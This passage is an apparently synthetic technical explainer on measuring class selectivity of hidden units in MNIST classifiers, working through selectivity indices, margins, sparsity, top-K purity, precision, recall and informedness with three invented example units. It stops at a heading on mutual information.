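# Class selectivity of hidden units: measuring digit-specific activation and testing whether it matters

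## Hidden units, digit classes and what importance can mean

A unit inside a neural network classifier is class-selective if it responds more strongly to inputs of one class than to inputs of the others. In a network that reads handwritten digits, such a unit might give large values on images of a 7 and small values on everything else. Researchers measure selectivity because it gives a readable description of a system that otherwise consists of thousands of numbers. Selectivity alone does not show that the unit is the part of the network that recognises sevens, or that the network would read sevens badly without it. Much experimental work has tested the second claim.

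### The digits and the classifier

Much of the small-scale work uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, describe a training set of 60,000 images and a test set of 10,000. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 (no ink) to 255 (full ink), and has a label from 0 to 9. Census Bureau employees wrote half the digits and high-school students wrote the other half. No writer contributed to both sets.

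Selectivity scores are usually averages over the test set, so it matters whose handwriting is in it. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traced the test images back to their writers and found that 4,999 of the 10,000 came from only 48 Census Bureau employees. These images are very clean and contribute little to the total test error. LeCun and colleagues place the cleaner images in the first half of the file, while Yadav and Bottou place them in the second. Anyone who scores units on half the test set to save time should therefore draw images from both halves.

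A linear classifier, which has no hidden units, misclassifies 12.0% of the test images when they aren't preprocessed. A network with one hidden layer of 800 units misclassifies 1.6%. There is little doubt, then, that hidden units matter collectively, but researchers disagree about which ones matter individually and why.

A very small network is enough to show the mechanics. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained one with 784 inputs (one per pixel), a first hidden layer of 20 units, a second of 10, and 10 outputs. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero:

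a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Replacing negative totals with zero is called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and it makes every activation either zero, when the unit is silent, or positive. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to the sum, but Meyes and colleagues left it out. The second hidden layer does the same with the 20 activations of the first. The output layer then forms ten weighted sums, one per digit, and a function called softmax converts them into ten positive numbers that add up to one. The digit with the largest number is the network's prediction. After 100 passes through the training set, this network classified 94.64% of the test images correctly, ranging from 91.4% on the 8s to 98.4% on the 1s. That is poor by MNIST standards, but the network has only 30 hidden units, few enough to examine each one.

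A hidden unit is any unit between the input and the output. In a fully connected layer like the ones above, it is a single neuron. In a convolutional layer, it is a feature map, the grid of values produced by sliding one small filter across the image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, use "unit" for both and average each feature map over its positions, so that either kind gives one number per image. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, exclude output units from every analysis because a classifier's output layer is class-selective by definition.

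The size of the hidden layer is largely arbitrary. Yadav and Bottou trained networks with one hidden layer of 300 to 1,100 units and found no statistically significant differences in MNIST test performance. Networks with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ almost fourfold in their number of hidden units, and we can't infer from accuracy how any of them divides the task among its units.

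### The activation table

Every selectivity score starts from a table of each hidden unit's activation on each test image, recorded without changing the trained network's weights. The table has one row per image and one column per unit, plus a column for the correct label. For the network of Meyes and colleagues, it has 10,000 rows and 30 activation columns. Morcos and colleagues used two hidden layers of 128 units each for their MNIST selectivity tests, which makes 256 activation columns.

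The simplest summary of a column is its set of class-conditional means. The class-conditional mean of unit u for class c is the unit's average activation over all test images of that class:

μ(u, c) = (sum of u's activations on the images of class c) / (number of images of class c)

A unit's class-conditional mean for a digit is its average activation over all test images of that digit. If the test set has only four 3s and a unit's activations on them are 0, 1.0, 1.0 and 2.0, its mean for 3 is 1.0. Each unit has ten such means, and its preferred class is the digit with the highest one. Every unit that activates on at least one test image has a highest mean, even if the other nine are almost as high, so having a preferred class does not make a unit meaningfully selective.

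Three invented units will serve as test cases for the scores. Suppose the test set has 100 images of each digit, 1,000 in all. Unit A gives 5.0 on ten of the sevens and 0 on every other image. Unit B gives 3.0 on every seven and 2.0 on every other image. Unit C gives 2.0 on every 4 and every 9, and 0 otherwise. With identical rows merged, their activation table looks like this:

| Images | Number of images | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
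|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of the 7s | 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| The remaining 7s | 90 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| All 4s | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All 9s | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All 0s, 1s, 2s, 3s, 5s, 6s and 8s | 700 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

A and B both have 7 as their preferred class, although their columns have very little in common. A is inactive on most sevens, while B is active on every image in the set. C is tied between 4 and 9, so a program that takes the first maximum will report 4.

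To see how selective a unit is, one has to read down its column in such a table, because the row for a single image shows only how the unit responds to that image. Units B and C both give 2.0 on an image of a 4, but C singles out 4s and 9s while B gives the same value to nearly everything. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) compared the units most active on an example image of a class with the units most selective for that class, and found that the two sets formed different clusters. A picture of which units are active for a digit is therefore a poor guide to which units are selective for it.

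The table also has a limitation that no choice of score can fix, because it records each unit's output but not what the later layers do with it. If we set all the outgoing weights of a unit in the last hidden layer to zero, the unit no longer affects the network's answer, but its column and every selectivity score computed from that column stay the same. Testing whether a unit matters therefore requires changing the network and measuring the effect.

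### Where the practice comes from

Describing a unit by what it responds to is a practice that comes from neuroscience. For most of that field's history, experimenters could record from only one or a few neurons at a time, so they presented many stimuli and noted which ones made the cell fire. A tuning curve plots a cell's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar of light. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) traces the tradition from Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 work, which found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular places, to "concept cells", which respond to one individual object largely regardless of how it looks. The ten class-conditional means of a digit unit are the equivalent of a tuning curve, except that digit classes, unlike angles, have no natural order.

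A selectivity index reduces a tuning curve to a single number. Morcos and colleagues used an index that compares a unit's mean activation for its preferred class with its mean activation for all the other classes. They based it on indices from studies of orientation and direction in the macaque visual cortex (De Valois and colleagues, 1982), visual motion (Britten and colleagues, 1992) and learned visual categories in the parietal cortex (Freedman and Assad, 2006).

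Researchers then looked for similar units in artificial networks and found many. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes some influential examples, including units selective for cat faces and human bodies and, in a network trained to predict text, a "sentiment neuron" whose activation tracked whether a passage was positive or negative. People came to call such units detectors, which implies a function in the network that nobody has measured when the unit is named.

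By then neuroscientists had begun to doubt the approach. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that clearly tuned neurons are relatively uncommon, and that neurons with ambiguous tuning often carry a lot of information about the task, particularly when analysed as a population. So much of the evidence on whether selective units matter comes from artificial networks because silencing a unit there takes one line of code, while silencing a single neuron in the brain and observing the consequences is technically difficult.

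### Three questions about importance

"Important" has several meanings in this literature. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) report three measures of importance separately, arguing that they are not interchangeable. They also note that earlier studies used different measures. Morcos and colleagues looked at a unit's contribution to performance across all classes, while a follow-up by Zhou and colleagues looked at accuracy on individual classes. The choice of measure can change the result. When Meyes and colleagues removed one unit from their network, overall accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points, but the digit 1 was affected much more than any other. The meaning of "neuron" also varies between papers. Chen and colleagues use it for a single connection weight, and by that count the network of Meyes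 and colleagues has 15,980 neurons instead of 30.

Settling on a yardstick still leaves three questions that are easy to run together.

One question is whether a trained network uses its selective units. Ablation tests this directly by fixing a unit's activation at a constant, usually zero, and measuring the change in performance. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes an experiment that silenced class-specific units in a general-purpose audio model, including 26 shared by the classes "classical" and "jazz". Silencing class-specific units affected classification more than silencing randomly chosen ones. The random comparison is essential because removing almost any set of units may do some harm.

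Ablation experiments are more informative when they test a prediction made in advance. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos consider it a weak hypothesis that selective units should exist if selectivity matters, because finding such units reveals little about whether the network depends on them. Their stronger version, translated to digits, would be that removing units selective for 7 should lower accuracy on sevens in proportion to each unit's selectivity. Their rival hypothesis is that the network relies on combinations of units, so removing a suitable weighted combination should do more damage than removing any single unit.

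Ablation cannot rule out that a network needs the information a unit carries, because the network may hold several copies of that information and lose no accuracy when any one is removed. Also, as Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Selectivity considered harmful*, ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit present. A drop in accuracy shows that this network, with these weights, relied on the unit, but not whether a different network could have managed without any unit of that kind.

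Selective units may be "necessary" to a particular trained network or to any accurate network, and some of the confusion comes from using the word for both. Ablation can test only the first meaning. To test the second, Leavitt and Morcos add a penalty on selectivity to the quantity that training minimises, and check whether the resulting network is less accurate than one trained normally. The two tests can disagree, just as a building may collapse when a column is removed even though the architect could have designed it without that column.

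*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective units does more damage in the early epochs (passes through the training data) than in later ones. Selective units might therefore help a network learn but be largely unnecessary once it is trained. Ablating units only in the trained network would not reveal this.

The remaining question is whether more selectivity would help. This matters in practice because a designer who wants networks that people can interpret might encourage selective units and hope for better accuracy as well. The same training method can test this by reversing the sign of the added term, so that training rewards selectivity. The answers to the other two questions do not settle this one, because a network could need some selectivity and still get worse with more.

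Comparing existing networks takes less effort but is a less reliable way to approach the last two questions. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that common techniques such as dropout (silencing random units during training) and batch normalisation (rescaling activations within each batch of training images) reduce selectivity without reducing performance. This is some evidence that high selectivity is not required. But both techniques also change other aspects of how a network learns, and a benefit from those changes could hide any harm from the lost selectivity.

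## Class averages, margins and activation sparsity

A digit unit's ten class-conditional means describe it quite fully, but a network with 256 hidden units has 2,560 of them. To compare units or whole networks, researchers reduce each unit's means, or its whole column of the activation table, to a single score. These scores differ in what they compare the preferred class with and what they divide by, and those choices are enough to change the ranking of units A, B and C.

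### The selectivity index

The selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, which some later papers call CCMAS (class-conditional mean activation selectivity), is calculated from one activation per image, so researchers first average each feature map over its positions. Leavitt and Morcos average after the ReLU, which can give a different result from averaging before it. For example, a map with two positions, 4.0 and −4.0, averages 2.0 after the ReLU and 0 before it. Averaging also discards how concentrated the response was. A 4 by 4 map with a single 8.0 and zeros elsewhere has the same average, 0.5, as a map with 0.5 at every position.

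Call the highest of the unit's ten class-conditional means μ_max and the average of the other nine μ_rest. The index is their difference divided by their sum:

selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Unit B has a mean of 3.0 on sevens and 2.0 on every other digit, so its index is 1.0 / 5.0 = 0.2. Unit A gives 5.0 on ten of the hundred sevens and 0 on everything else, so its mean on sevens is 0.5 and its index is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0. Unit C has a mean of 2.0 on both fours and nines and 0 on the other eight digits. If fours are taken as the highest class, the other nine means average 0.22, so the index is 1.78 / 2.22 = 0.8.

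If no activation is negative, the index runs from 0, when all ten means are equal, to 1, when only one class activates the unit. Dividing by the sum makes the index depend only on the ratio of the two means. If μ_max is r times μ_rest, the index is (r − 1) / (r + 1), so 0.2 means a ratio of 1.5, 0.8 a ratio of 9 and 0.9 a ratio of 19. A step of 0.1 near the top of the scale is a much larger change in the ratio than the same step near the bottom.

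The selectivity index of a dead unit, one that is silent on every test image, would be 0 / 0. Leavitt and Morcos add 0.0000001 to the denominator, which makes the index 0. In *Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules*, Park (2022) trained MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 256 units and added the same constant after a few experiments returned undefined values. With this constant, a dead unit gets the same score as a live unit that responds equally to all ten digits, so anyone who averages the index over a layer should also report the number of dead units.

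Papers also differ slightly in how they compute μ_rest. Park's formula averages the nine remaining class means, while Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, average over all images outside the preferred class. The results agree when every class has the same number of images and differ a little on MNIST, where class sizes aren't quite equal. A coding error can change the scores far more. The printed pseudocode omits the division by nine in Park's formula, so code written from it would score unit B at −0.71 and unit C at 0.

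### Where the index misleads

Unit A has a perfect index of 1.0 although it does not activate on 90 of the 100 sevens. Gale and colleagues constructed a more extreme case, a unit that responds to only one image. Its index is also 1.0, the same as for a unit that responds strongly to every image of one class and to no others.

*Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, a neuroscience paper that uses this kind of index, excluded any value if the summed activity was close to zero or if the 95% confidence interval, estimated by repeatedly resampling the trials, was wider than 0.66. Resampling the test images in the same way would flag the one-image unit, since about 37% of the resamples would miss its only active image and give an index of 0. It would not flag unit A, because practically every resample contains at least one of A's ten active images, and one is enough for an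 index of exactly 1.0.

Unit B, by contrast, has an index of only 0.2, even though a threshold of 2.5 separates the sevens without error. The index is low because the unit's resting level of 2.0 cancels in the numerator but is added twice in the denominator. Gale and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a unit responds strongly to all classes and 0.1 more strongly to one of them. The images that activate it most all belong to that class, but its index is 0.06.

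Such an offset need not affect the network's output. Suppose we lower B's bias by 2.0, so that B gives 1.0 on sevens and 0 on the rest, and compensate by adding twice B's outgoing weight to the bias of each unit it feeds. The network's output on every test image stays the same, but B's index rises from 0.2 to 1.0. Offsets also affect comparisons between activation functions. Park's hidden units use a sigmoid, which maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1 and returns 0.5 when the sum is zero. This gives them a built-in offset that ReLU units lack, so it would be unwise to compare the two kinds by their index.

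Unit C shows what happens when a unit has two favourite classes. The index compares the 4s with the average of the other nine digits, and eight zeros dilute the equally strong response to the 9s. In general, a unit that responds equally to k out of n equally large classes, and not at all to the others, has an index of

(n − k) / (n + k − 2)

A unit that responds equally to two classes out of ten, and not at all to the rest, has an index of 0.8. With two classes out of a thousand the index is 0.998, and even with fifty it is 0.91. In large image classifiers, a high index therefore doesn't show that a unit responds to only one class. Gale and colleagues recorded from AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and found an index above 0.9 in 1,487 of the 2,239 units they sampled in its last hidden layer. When they recalculated the index with each unit's second-best class treated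 as the preferred one, the layer's average fell only from 0.848 to 0.831. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws.

Units that respond to several classes seem to be common in ten-class networks too. *Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)* (2019) reports that most hidden units in the two layers examined were active for three or fewer of the ten classes. A unit that responds equally to three of ten classes and not at all to the rest has a selectivity index of 0.64, so a unit can have a fairly high index without distinguishing between the digits it responds to.

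The index also misses units that identify a class by being inactive for it. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) describes such "selectively off" units and points out that inactivity has no special value in an artificial network, whereas a biological neuron uses energy when it fires. A unit that outputs 0 on every seven and 2.0 on every other digit identifies sevens perfectly, but the other nine digits tie for its preferred class and its index is 0.06.

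Finally, the index breaks down when activations can be negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, but the outputs of some other activation functions and values recorded before the ReLU can be. If μ_max is 0.5 and μ_rest is −0.4, the difference is 0.9, the sum is 0.1 and the index is 9. If they are 0.4 and −0.5, the difference is still 0.9, but the sum is −0.1 and the index is −9.

There are two obvious repairs, and neither is very good. The first is to clip the index to the range from −1 to 1. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* does this in its plots, but here it would give the unit with an index of 9 the same score as unit A. The second is to subtract the unit's lowest activation from all its activations so that none is negative. This adds an offset whose size depends on a single image. If the lowest activation is −1.0, the means of 0.5 and −0.4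 become 1.5 and 0.6, and the index is 0.43. If one odd image lowers the minimum to −3.0, the index drops to 0.15.

### The preferred-class margin

The preferred-class margin does without a denominator and compares the preferred class with its closest rival only:

margin = μ_max − μ_second

Here μ_second is the second-highest class mean. The margin is 0.5 for unit A, 1.0 for unit B and 0 for unit C. A constant offset cancels in the subtraction, so B has the same margin whatever its resting level, and negative means cause no trouble. C's margin of 0 shows its tie between 4 and 9. But very different units can have a margin of 0. C, which separates 4s and 9s from the other eight digits without error, has the same margin as a dead unit.

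A raw margin also depends on the scale of a unit's activations, which is arbitrary in a ReLU network. Multiplying B's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten raises its margin to 10 without changing the network's output. One unit may therefore have a larger raw margin than another only because of how training divided the scale between incoming and outgoing weights.

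Trained networks do contain units with very different scales. Gale and colleagues measured several units in VGG-16, a network trained to recognise scenes, that earlier work had labelled bus detectors. One had a mean activation of 131.9 on buses and 16.1 on other images, and another had 54.0 and 5.9. The gap is 116 for one and 48 for the other, although their indices are nearly the same, at 0.78 and 0.80. (These are gaps to the average of all other images, not to a runner-up class, but the problem of scale is the same.)

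To compare margins between units, we have to divide each margin by something that grows with the unit's scale, such as the standard deviation of its activations over the whole test set. This is 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.80 for C, which gives normalised margins of 1.0, 3.3 and 0. With ten equally large classes, the highest possible score is 3.3. B reaches it because its activation has one constant value on sevens and another on everything else. Shifting or rescaling a unit's activations doesn't change this score, so it is the safest of the margins for comparing units.

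Neuroscientists use similar scores. *The Interaction of Cue Type and Its Associated Behavioral Response* uses Cohen's d, the difference between a neuron's mean responses to its preferred stimulus and the other stimulus, divided by the standard deviation. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* adds an index of this type because it was more reliable for noisy recordings. The score depends on which standard deviation is used. If we use the pooled standard deviation within the preferred and runner-up classes, A's score falls to 0.47 because its response to sevens varies so much. B has no finite score because its activation does not vary within a class.

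Another option is to divide by the unit's largest activation on any test image, which gives 0.1 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. The result is easy to explain and always lies between 0 and 1 for a ReLU unit, but it depends on one extreme image. It also depends on the unit's offset, which is included in the denominator. B, for example, would score 1.0 without its resting level of 2.0.

An older index from visual neuroscience also divides by a maximum, in this case the largest class mean. As *A model of human motor sequence learning explains facilitation and interference effects* explains, Moody and colleagues introduced it to measure tuning to eight directions. For k classes it is

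d = (k − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₖ) / μ_max) / (k − 1)

This simplifies to d = 1 − μ_rest / μ_max, which is 1.0 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.89 for C. The selectivity index equals d / (2 − d), so both measures always rank units in the same order, and changing the denominator does not reveal the problem with unit C. Comparing the preferred class with the runner-up, instead of with the average of all the others, does reveal it.

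### Lifetime, population and Hoyer sparsity

The index and the margin both need the class labels. Sparsity scores do not, because they only describe how much of the time a unit, or how much of a layer, is inactive. There are two ways to count, one going down a column of the activation table and one going along a row:

lifetime sparsity of a unit = (images on which it is silent) / (all images)

population sparsity of an image = (units silent on it) / (all units)

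Unit A is silent on 990 of the 1,000 images, B on none and C on 800, so their lifetime sparsities are 99%, 0% and 80%. Population sparsity is the fraction of units that are silent on a single image. It is one third on an image of a 4, where only A is silent, and two thirds on an image of an 8, where A and C are silent.

After a ReLU, a unit is "silent" when its activation is zero, but other activation functions need a cutoff. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, counts a unit as inactive when its absolute activation is at most 0.0001 in one task and 0.0000001 in another. A sigmoid unit never reaches exactly zero, so its lifetime sparsity could take almost any value, depending on the cutoff.

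Averaged over the whole table, the two counts always agree, because both equal the share of zeros in it. For the three example units that share is 59.7%. Graded measures, which also take the size of the activations into account, need not agree in this way. A common one in neuroscience is due to Vinje and Gallant. As *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* sets out, it can be applied either to one unit's responses to n stimuli or to the responses of n units to one stimulus:

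S = (1 − (mean of the responses)² / (mean of the squared responses)) / (1 − 1/n)

*Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* warns that lifetime and population sparseness can be surprisingly poorly correlated for some coding schemes. A paper that reports "sparsity" should therefore state which of the two it measured.

Hoyer sparsity is another graded measure. It comes from Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, a paper on splitting a table of data into non-negative parts. For a list of n non-negative numbers, not all zero, it is

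H = (√n − (sum of the numbers) / √(sum of their squares)) / (√n − 1)

*Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009) gives the end points of H, which are 1 for a list with a single non-zero entry and 0 for a list of equal positive entries. If m entries share one positive value and the rest are zero, the fraction in the numerator is √m. Unit A has ten equal non-zero activations among 1,000 images, so H = (31.6 − 3.2) / 30.6 = 0.93. Unit C has 200, which gives H = 0.57, and unit B has H = 0.01.

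We can again apply the formula to a column or a row, and Leon reports both. Park calculates H over the 256 hidden units for each of the 10,000 test images and averages the results. Park's H is therefore a population measure, while the selectivity index in the same experiments describes single units.

Multiplying every number in a list by the same factor does not change H, which is useful because the scale of a ReLU unit is arbitrary. But *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) remarks that H arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. For example, a unit that outputs 100 on one image and 1 on each of the other 999 has an H of 0.69, even though it is active on every image.

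The Hoyer score also depends on the length of the list. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested common measures against six criteria, and Hoyer's failed only one, which requires the score to stay the same when every entry is duplicated. The Gini index passed all six. Suppose only one unit in a layer of ten is active on an image, so that H is 1.0. If we duplicate every unit, two out of twenty are active and H falls to 0.88, although the share of silent units is still 90%. Per-image Hoyer scores are therefore best compared between layers of the same width.

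### Silence without a preference

The table collects the scores of the three example units.

| Score | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Preferred-class margin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Margin / standard deviation | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Margin / largest activation | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Lifetime sparsity | 99% | 0% | 80% |
| Hoyer sparsity over images | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.57 |

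The index ranks A highest and B lowest, whereas every version of the margin ranks B first. A has the maximum index because it never responds to another digit, but it is silent on 90 sevens, which lowers its mean to 0.5 and reduces its margin. B's resting level of 2.0 removes most of its index but doesn't affect its raw margin.

The sparsity scores rank the units in the same order as the index because zeros outside the preferred class lower μ_rest, which raises the index. Gale and colleagues make this point about an AlexNet unit with an index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies. Its activation was zero on nearly 600,000 of about 720,000 images, including 72 of the monarch butterfly images.

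A sparse unit is not necessarily selective. Suppose unit A's ten active images were one of each digit instead of ten sevens. Its lifetime sparsity would still be 99% and its Hoyer sparsity 0.93, but all ten class means would be 0.05, so the index and the margin would both be 0. Such a unit might respond to a smudge or an unusually thick stroke, which can appear in any digit. A unit can also be selective without being sparse. For example, a unit with an activation of 5.0 on sevens and 0.2 on everything else is active on every image, and its index is 0.92.

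Some of the confusion comes from the vocabulary. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* measures selectivity with "lifetime sparseness", the same formula as Vinje and Gallant's. That is reasonable because the paper applies the formula to a neuron's response to each stimulus condition, which is much like applying it to a digit unit's ten class means. Applied to individual images, the formula measures something else. For the rearranged unit A, it gives 0 over the class means and 0.99 over the images.

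Brain activity can be sparse without narrow tuning. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* found that only a small fraction of neurons in the rat auditory cortex responded vigorously to any given tone, although the neurons were broadly tuned to frequency. Half of the neurons did not respond significantly to any of the sounds, and the others' responses were often brief and usually small.

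Silent units can inflate sparsity in artificial networks in the same way. For example, one layer might have ten units that each respond to a different digit, while another has one unit that gives the same value on every image and nine dead units. Both layers have an average lifetime sparsity of 90%, a population sparsity of 90% on every image, and a per-image Hoyer score of 1.0. But the average selectivity index is 1.0 in the first layer and 0 in the second.

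One of Leon's networks was fairly similar to the layer with the dead units. It had 1,000 hidden units and learned a two-class task in which the label depends on three of forty inputs. Average lifetime sparsity was 0.863, but 83.3% of the units were dead, which implies that the live ones were silent on only about 18% of the samples. Leon also measured specialisation with a score that is 1 when all of a unit's activity falls in one class and 0 when it is spread evenly. The average was 0.024. Even if the dead units all counted as zero, the live ones would average only about 0.14.

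Gu (2024), in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, measured activation sparsity and class selectivity separately on MNIST. Wider hidden layers had a smaller share of active units per image, but a score for how class-specific the units were rose only slightly.

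## Top-K purity, precision, recall and mutual information

Class means and sparsity scores summarise a unit's whole column of the activation table. Many researchers look only at the images that activate the unit most, because a person would inspect those to guess what it responds to. If nearly all of them are sevens, the unit looks like a seven unit, even though most sevens may leave it inactive. Much of the disagreement about class-selective units comes from treating a pure list of top images as evidence about the whole class.

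### Top-K purity

Top-K purity is the share of a unit's K most activating images that belong to the commonest class among them. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the test images by the unit's activation, highest first.
2. Keep the first K images.
3. Count how many of them belong to each class.
4. Divide the largest count by K.

Purity depends only on how a unit's activations rank the images, so adding a constant to the activations or multiplying them by a positive number does not change it. Unit B, which gives 3.0 on every seven and 2.0 on every other image, has a selectivity index of only 0.2, but its top-10 and top-100 purity are both 1.0.

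For sparse units, top-K purity depends heavily on K. Unit A gives 5.0 on ten of the hundred sevens and 0 on the other 990 images, so its top-10 purity is 1.0. The other 90 images in its top 100 are tied at zero. If the program breaks ties at random, about eight of those 90 will be sevens and the purity will be about 0.18. If it keeps tied images in file order and the file lists the digits from 0 to 9, all 90 will be images of 0, and A will look like a unit for the digit 0 with a purity of 0.90. Shuffling the images before sorting prevents this error, and reporting how many of the K images activated the unit also helps.

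Ties matter at the top of the list as well. Unit C gives 2.0 on every 4 and every 9, so its top images are a random draw from 200 tied ones, half of each digit. Its purity averages 0.53 for K = 100 and 0.62 for K = 10. Both figures are above one half because the score counts whichever digit happens to be ahead, and a small draw is more often lopsided. (The same effect raises the purity expected by chance.)

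K should also be smaller than the smallest class. With K = 200, unit B's purity falls to 0.50 because there are only 100 sevens, and unit C's is also 0.50. Unequal class sizes cause a similar problem. If the test set had only 20 sevens, B's top-100 purity could not exceed 0.20, even if B still separated sevens from all other digits without error. Drawing the same number of images from each class before ranking avoids this.

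Leon uses "purity" in a second sense, to mean the largest class's share of a unit's activation. This is the highest class mean divided by the sum of all the class means, with absolute values in place of any negative activations. It gives 1.0 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.5 for C. If p is this share and there are ten classes, the selectivity index equals (10p − 1) / (8p + 1), so the two scores always rank ReLU units in the same order.

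### Precision and recall

Top-K purity is an automated version of a measure that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, called precision. They analysed two existing convolutional networks of the same design. One sorted photographs into the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and the other sorted them into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most and cut each one down to the region that caused the activation. Paid online workers then named the theme of the 60 pictures in their own words and marked the pictures that did not fit. A unit's precision is the share of pictures that fit. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%, the cut-off for further analysis.

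Human precision and top-K purity can differ widely for the same unit. If a hidden unit responded to closed loops, raters might call its theme "loops" and give it a precision of 1.0, but its purity would be low because loops occur in 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s.

In general, precision is the share of the images above some activation threshold that belong to the class. Recall, also called the hit rate, is the share of the class's images that are above the threshold:

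precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

At a threshold of 2.5, unit A has ten hits, no false alarms and 90 misses, so its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.10. Top-K purity is the precision at the threshold that admits K images, so it does not count misses.

Some papers swap the terms precision and recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the unit's activation as the truth and the class label as a prediction of it. Its "recall" is therefore what Zhou and colleagues call precision, so anyone comparing figures across papers should check the formula.

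Recall at perfect precision combines the two quantities in one score. It is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image of another class does. The class used is that of the image that activates the unit most. Unit A scores 0.10 and unit B scores 1.0. Unit C scores 0 because no 4 activates it more than every 9 does, and no 9 activates it more than every 4 does.

A score of 1.0 means that every image of the class activates the unit more than any image of another class. Neuroscientists and psychologists call such a unit localist, or a "grandmother cell". The score is very strict. If a single 4 gave unit B an activation of 3.5, B's recall at perfect precision for sevens would fall from 1.0 to 0. Gale and colleagues therefore also calculate recall at 95% precision, which allows a few images from other classes. B would still score 1.0 on that measure, because 100 of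 its top 101 images would be sevens, a precision of 99%.

### Maximum informedness

Recall at perfect precision uses a threshold above every image of the other classes. Maximum informedness instead uses whichever threshold and class give the largest gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

informedness = hits / (images of the class) − false alarms / (images of all other classes)

Unit A's best informedness is 0.10, with a hit rate of 0.10 and no false alarms. Unit B's is 1.0. For unit C, any threshold between 0 and 2.0 selects all the 4s but also 100 of the 900 other images, so informedness is 1.0 − 0.11 = 0.89.

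C's score is high for a unit that does not distinguish 4s from 9s, because the 9s make up only a ninth of the other images. This problem gets worse with more classes. A unit that responds equally to k out of n equally large classes, and not at all to the others, has an informedness of (n − k) / (n − 1). With a thousand classes, a unit that responds equally to fifty of them has an informedness of 0.95.

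Psychologists have long used a related score, d′ ("d-prime"), which also compares the hit rate with the false-alarm rate but first converts each into standard deviations of a normal curve. Hannagan, Ziegler and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning of Orthographic Representations in Baboons*, applied it to convolutional networks that they had trained to distinguish four-letter English words from nonwords, a task that baboons had learned in an earlier experiment. They called a unit selective for a letter, a letter pair or a letter triple if its d′ was above 2. Among 100 units in one network, they counted 12 selective for letters, 63 for pairs and 43 for triples. The counts add up to 118, so some units were selective for more than one thing. Unit C would pass the same test for both 4 and 9. (A hit rate of exactly 1 makes d′ infinite, but if we count half an image as a miss, C's d′ is 3.8 for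 each digit.)

The F1 score, which is another way to combine precision and recall, is less forgiving:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At a threshold of 2.5, the F1 score is 0.18 for unit A and 1.0 for unit B. At a threshold of 1.0, unit C's F1 score is 0.67 for both digit 4 and digit 9.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores of this kind by changing the labels but not the activations. In one test, they doubled the number of images with the label by adding it to random images. In the other, they removed the label from a random half of the images that had it. A sound score should fall in both tests. The share of top images with the label never fell when they added labels, because extra labels cannot make the top images fit any worse. For example, the descriptions "4 or 9" and "any digit" both give unit C a precision of 1.0, but their F1 scores are 1.0 and 0.33.

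Only five scores passed both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which is the number of hits divided by the number of images that are in the class, above the threshold or both. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of other images below the threshold, and informedness is a rescaled form of it. Both tested versions of balanced accuracy failed one of the tests, mainly on rare concepts. Informedness has a similar weakness, because it drops very little when a rare class is missing labels. The problem is mild on MNIST, where each digit makes up about a tenth of the images. If we remove the label from half the sevens, B's informedness drops from 1.0 to 0.95. For a class that makes up a thousandth of the images, it would drop only to 0.9995.

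### Mutual information and KL selectivity

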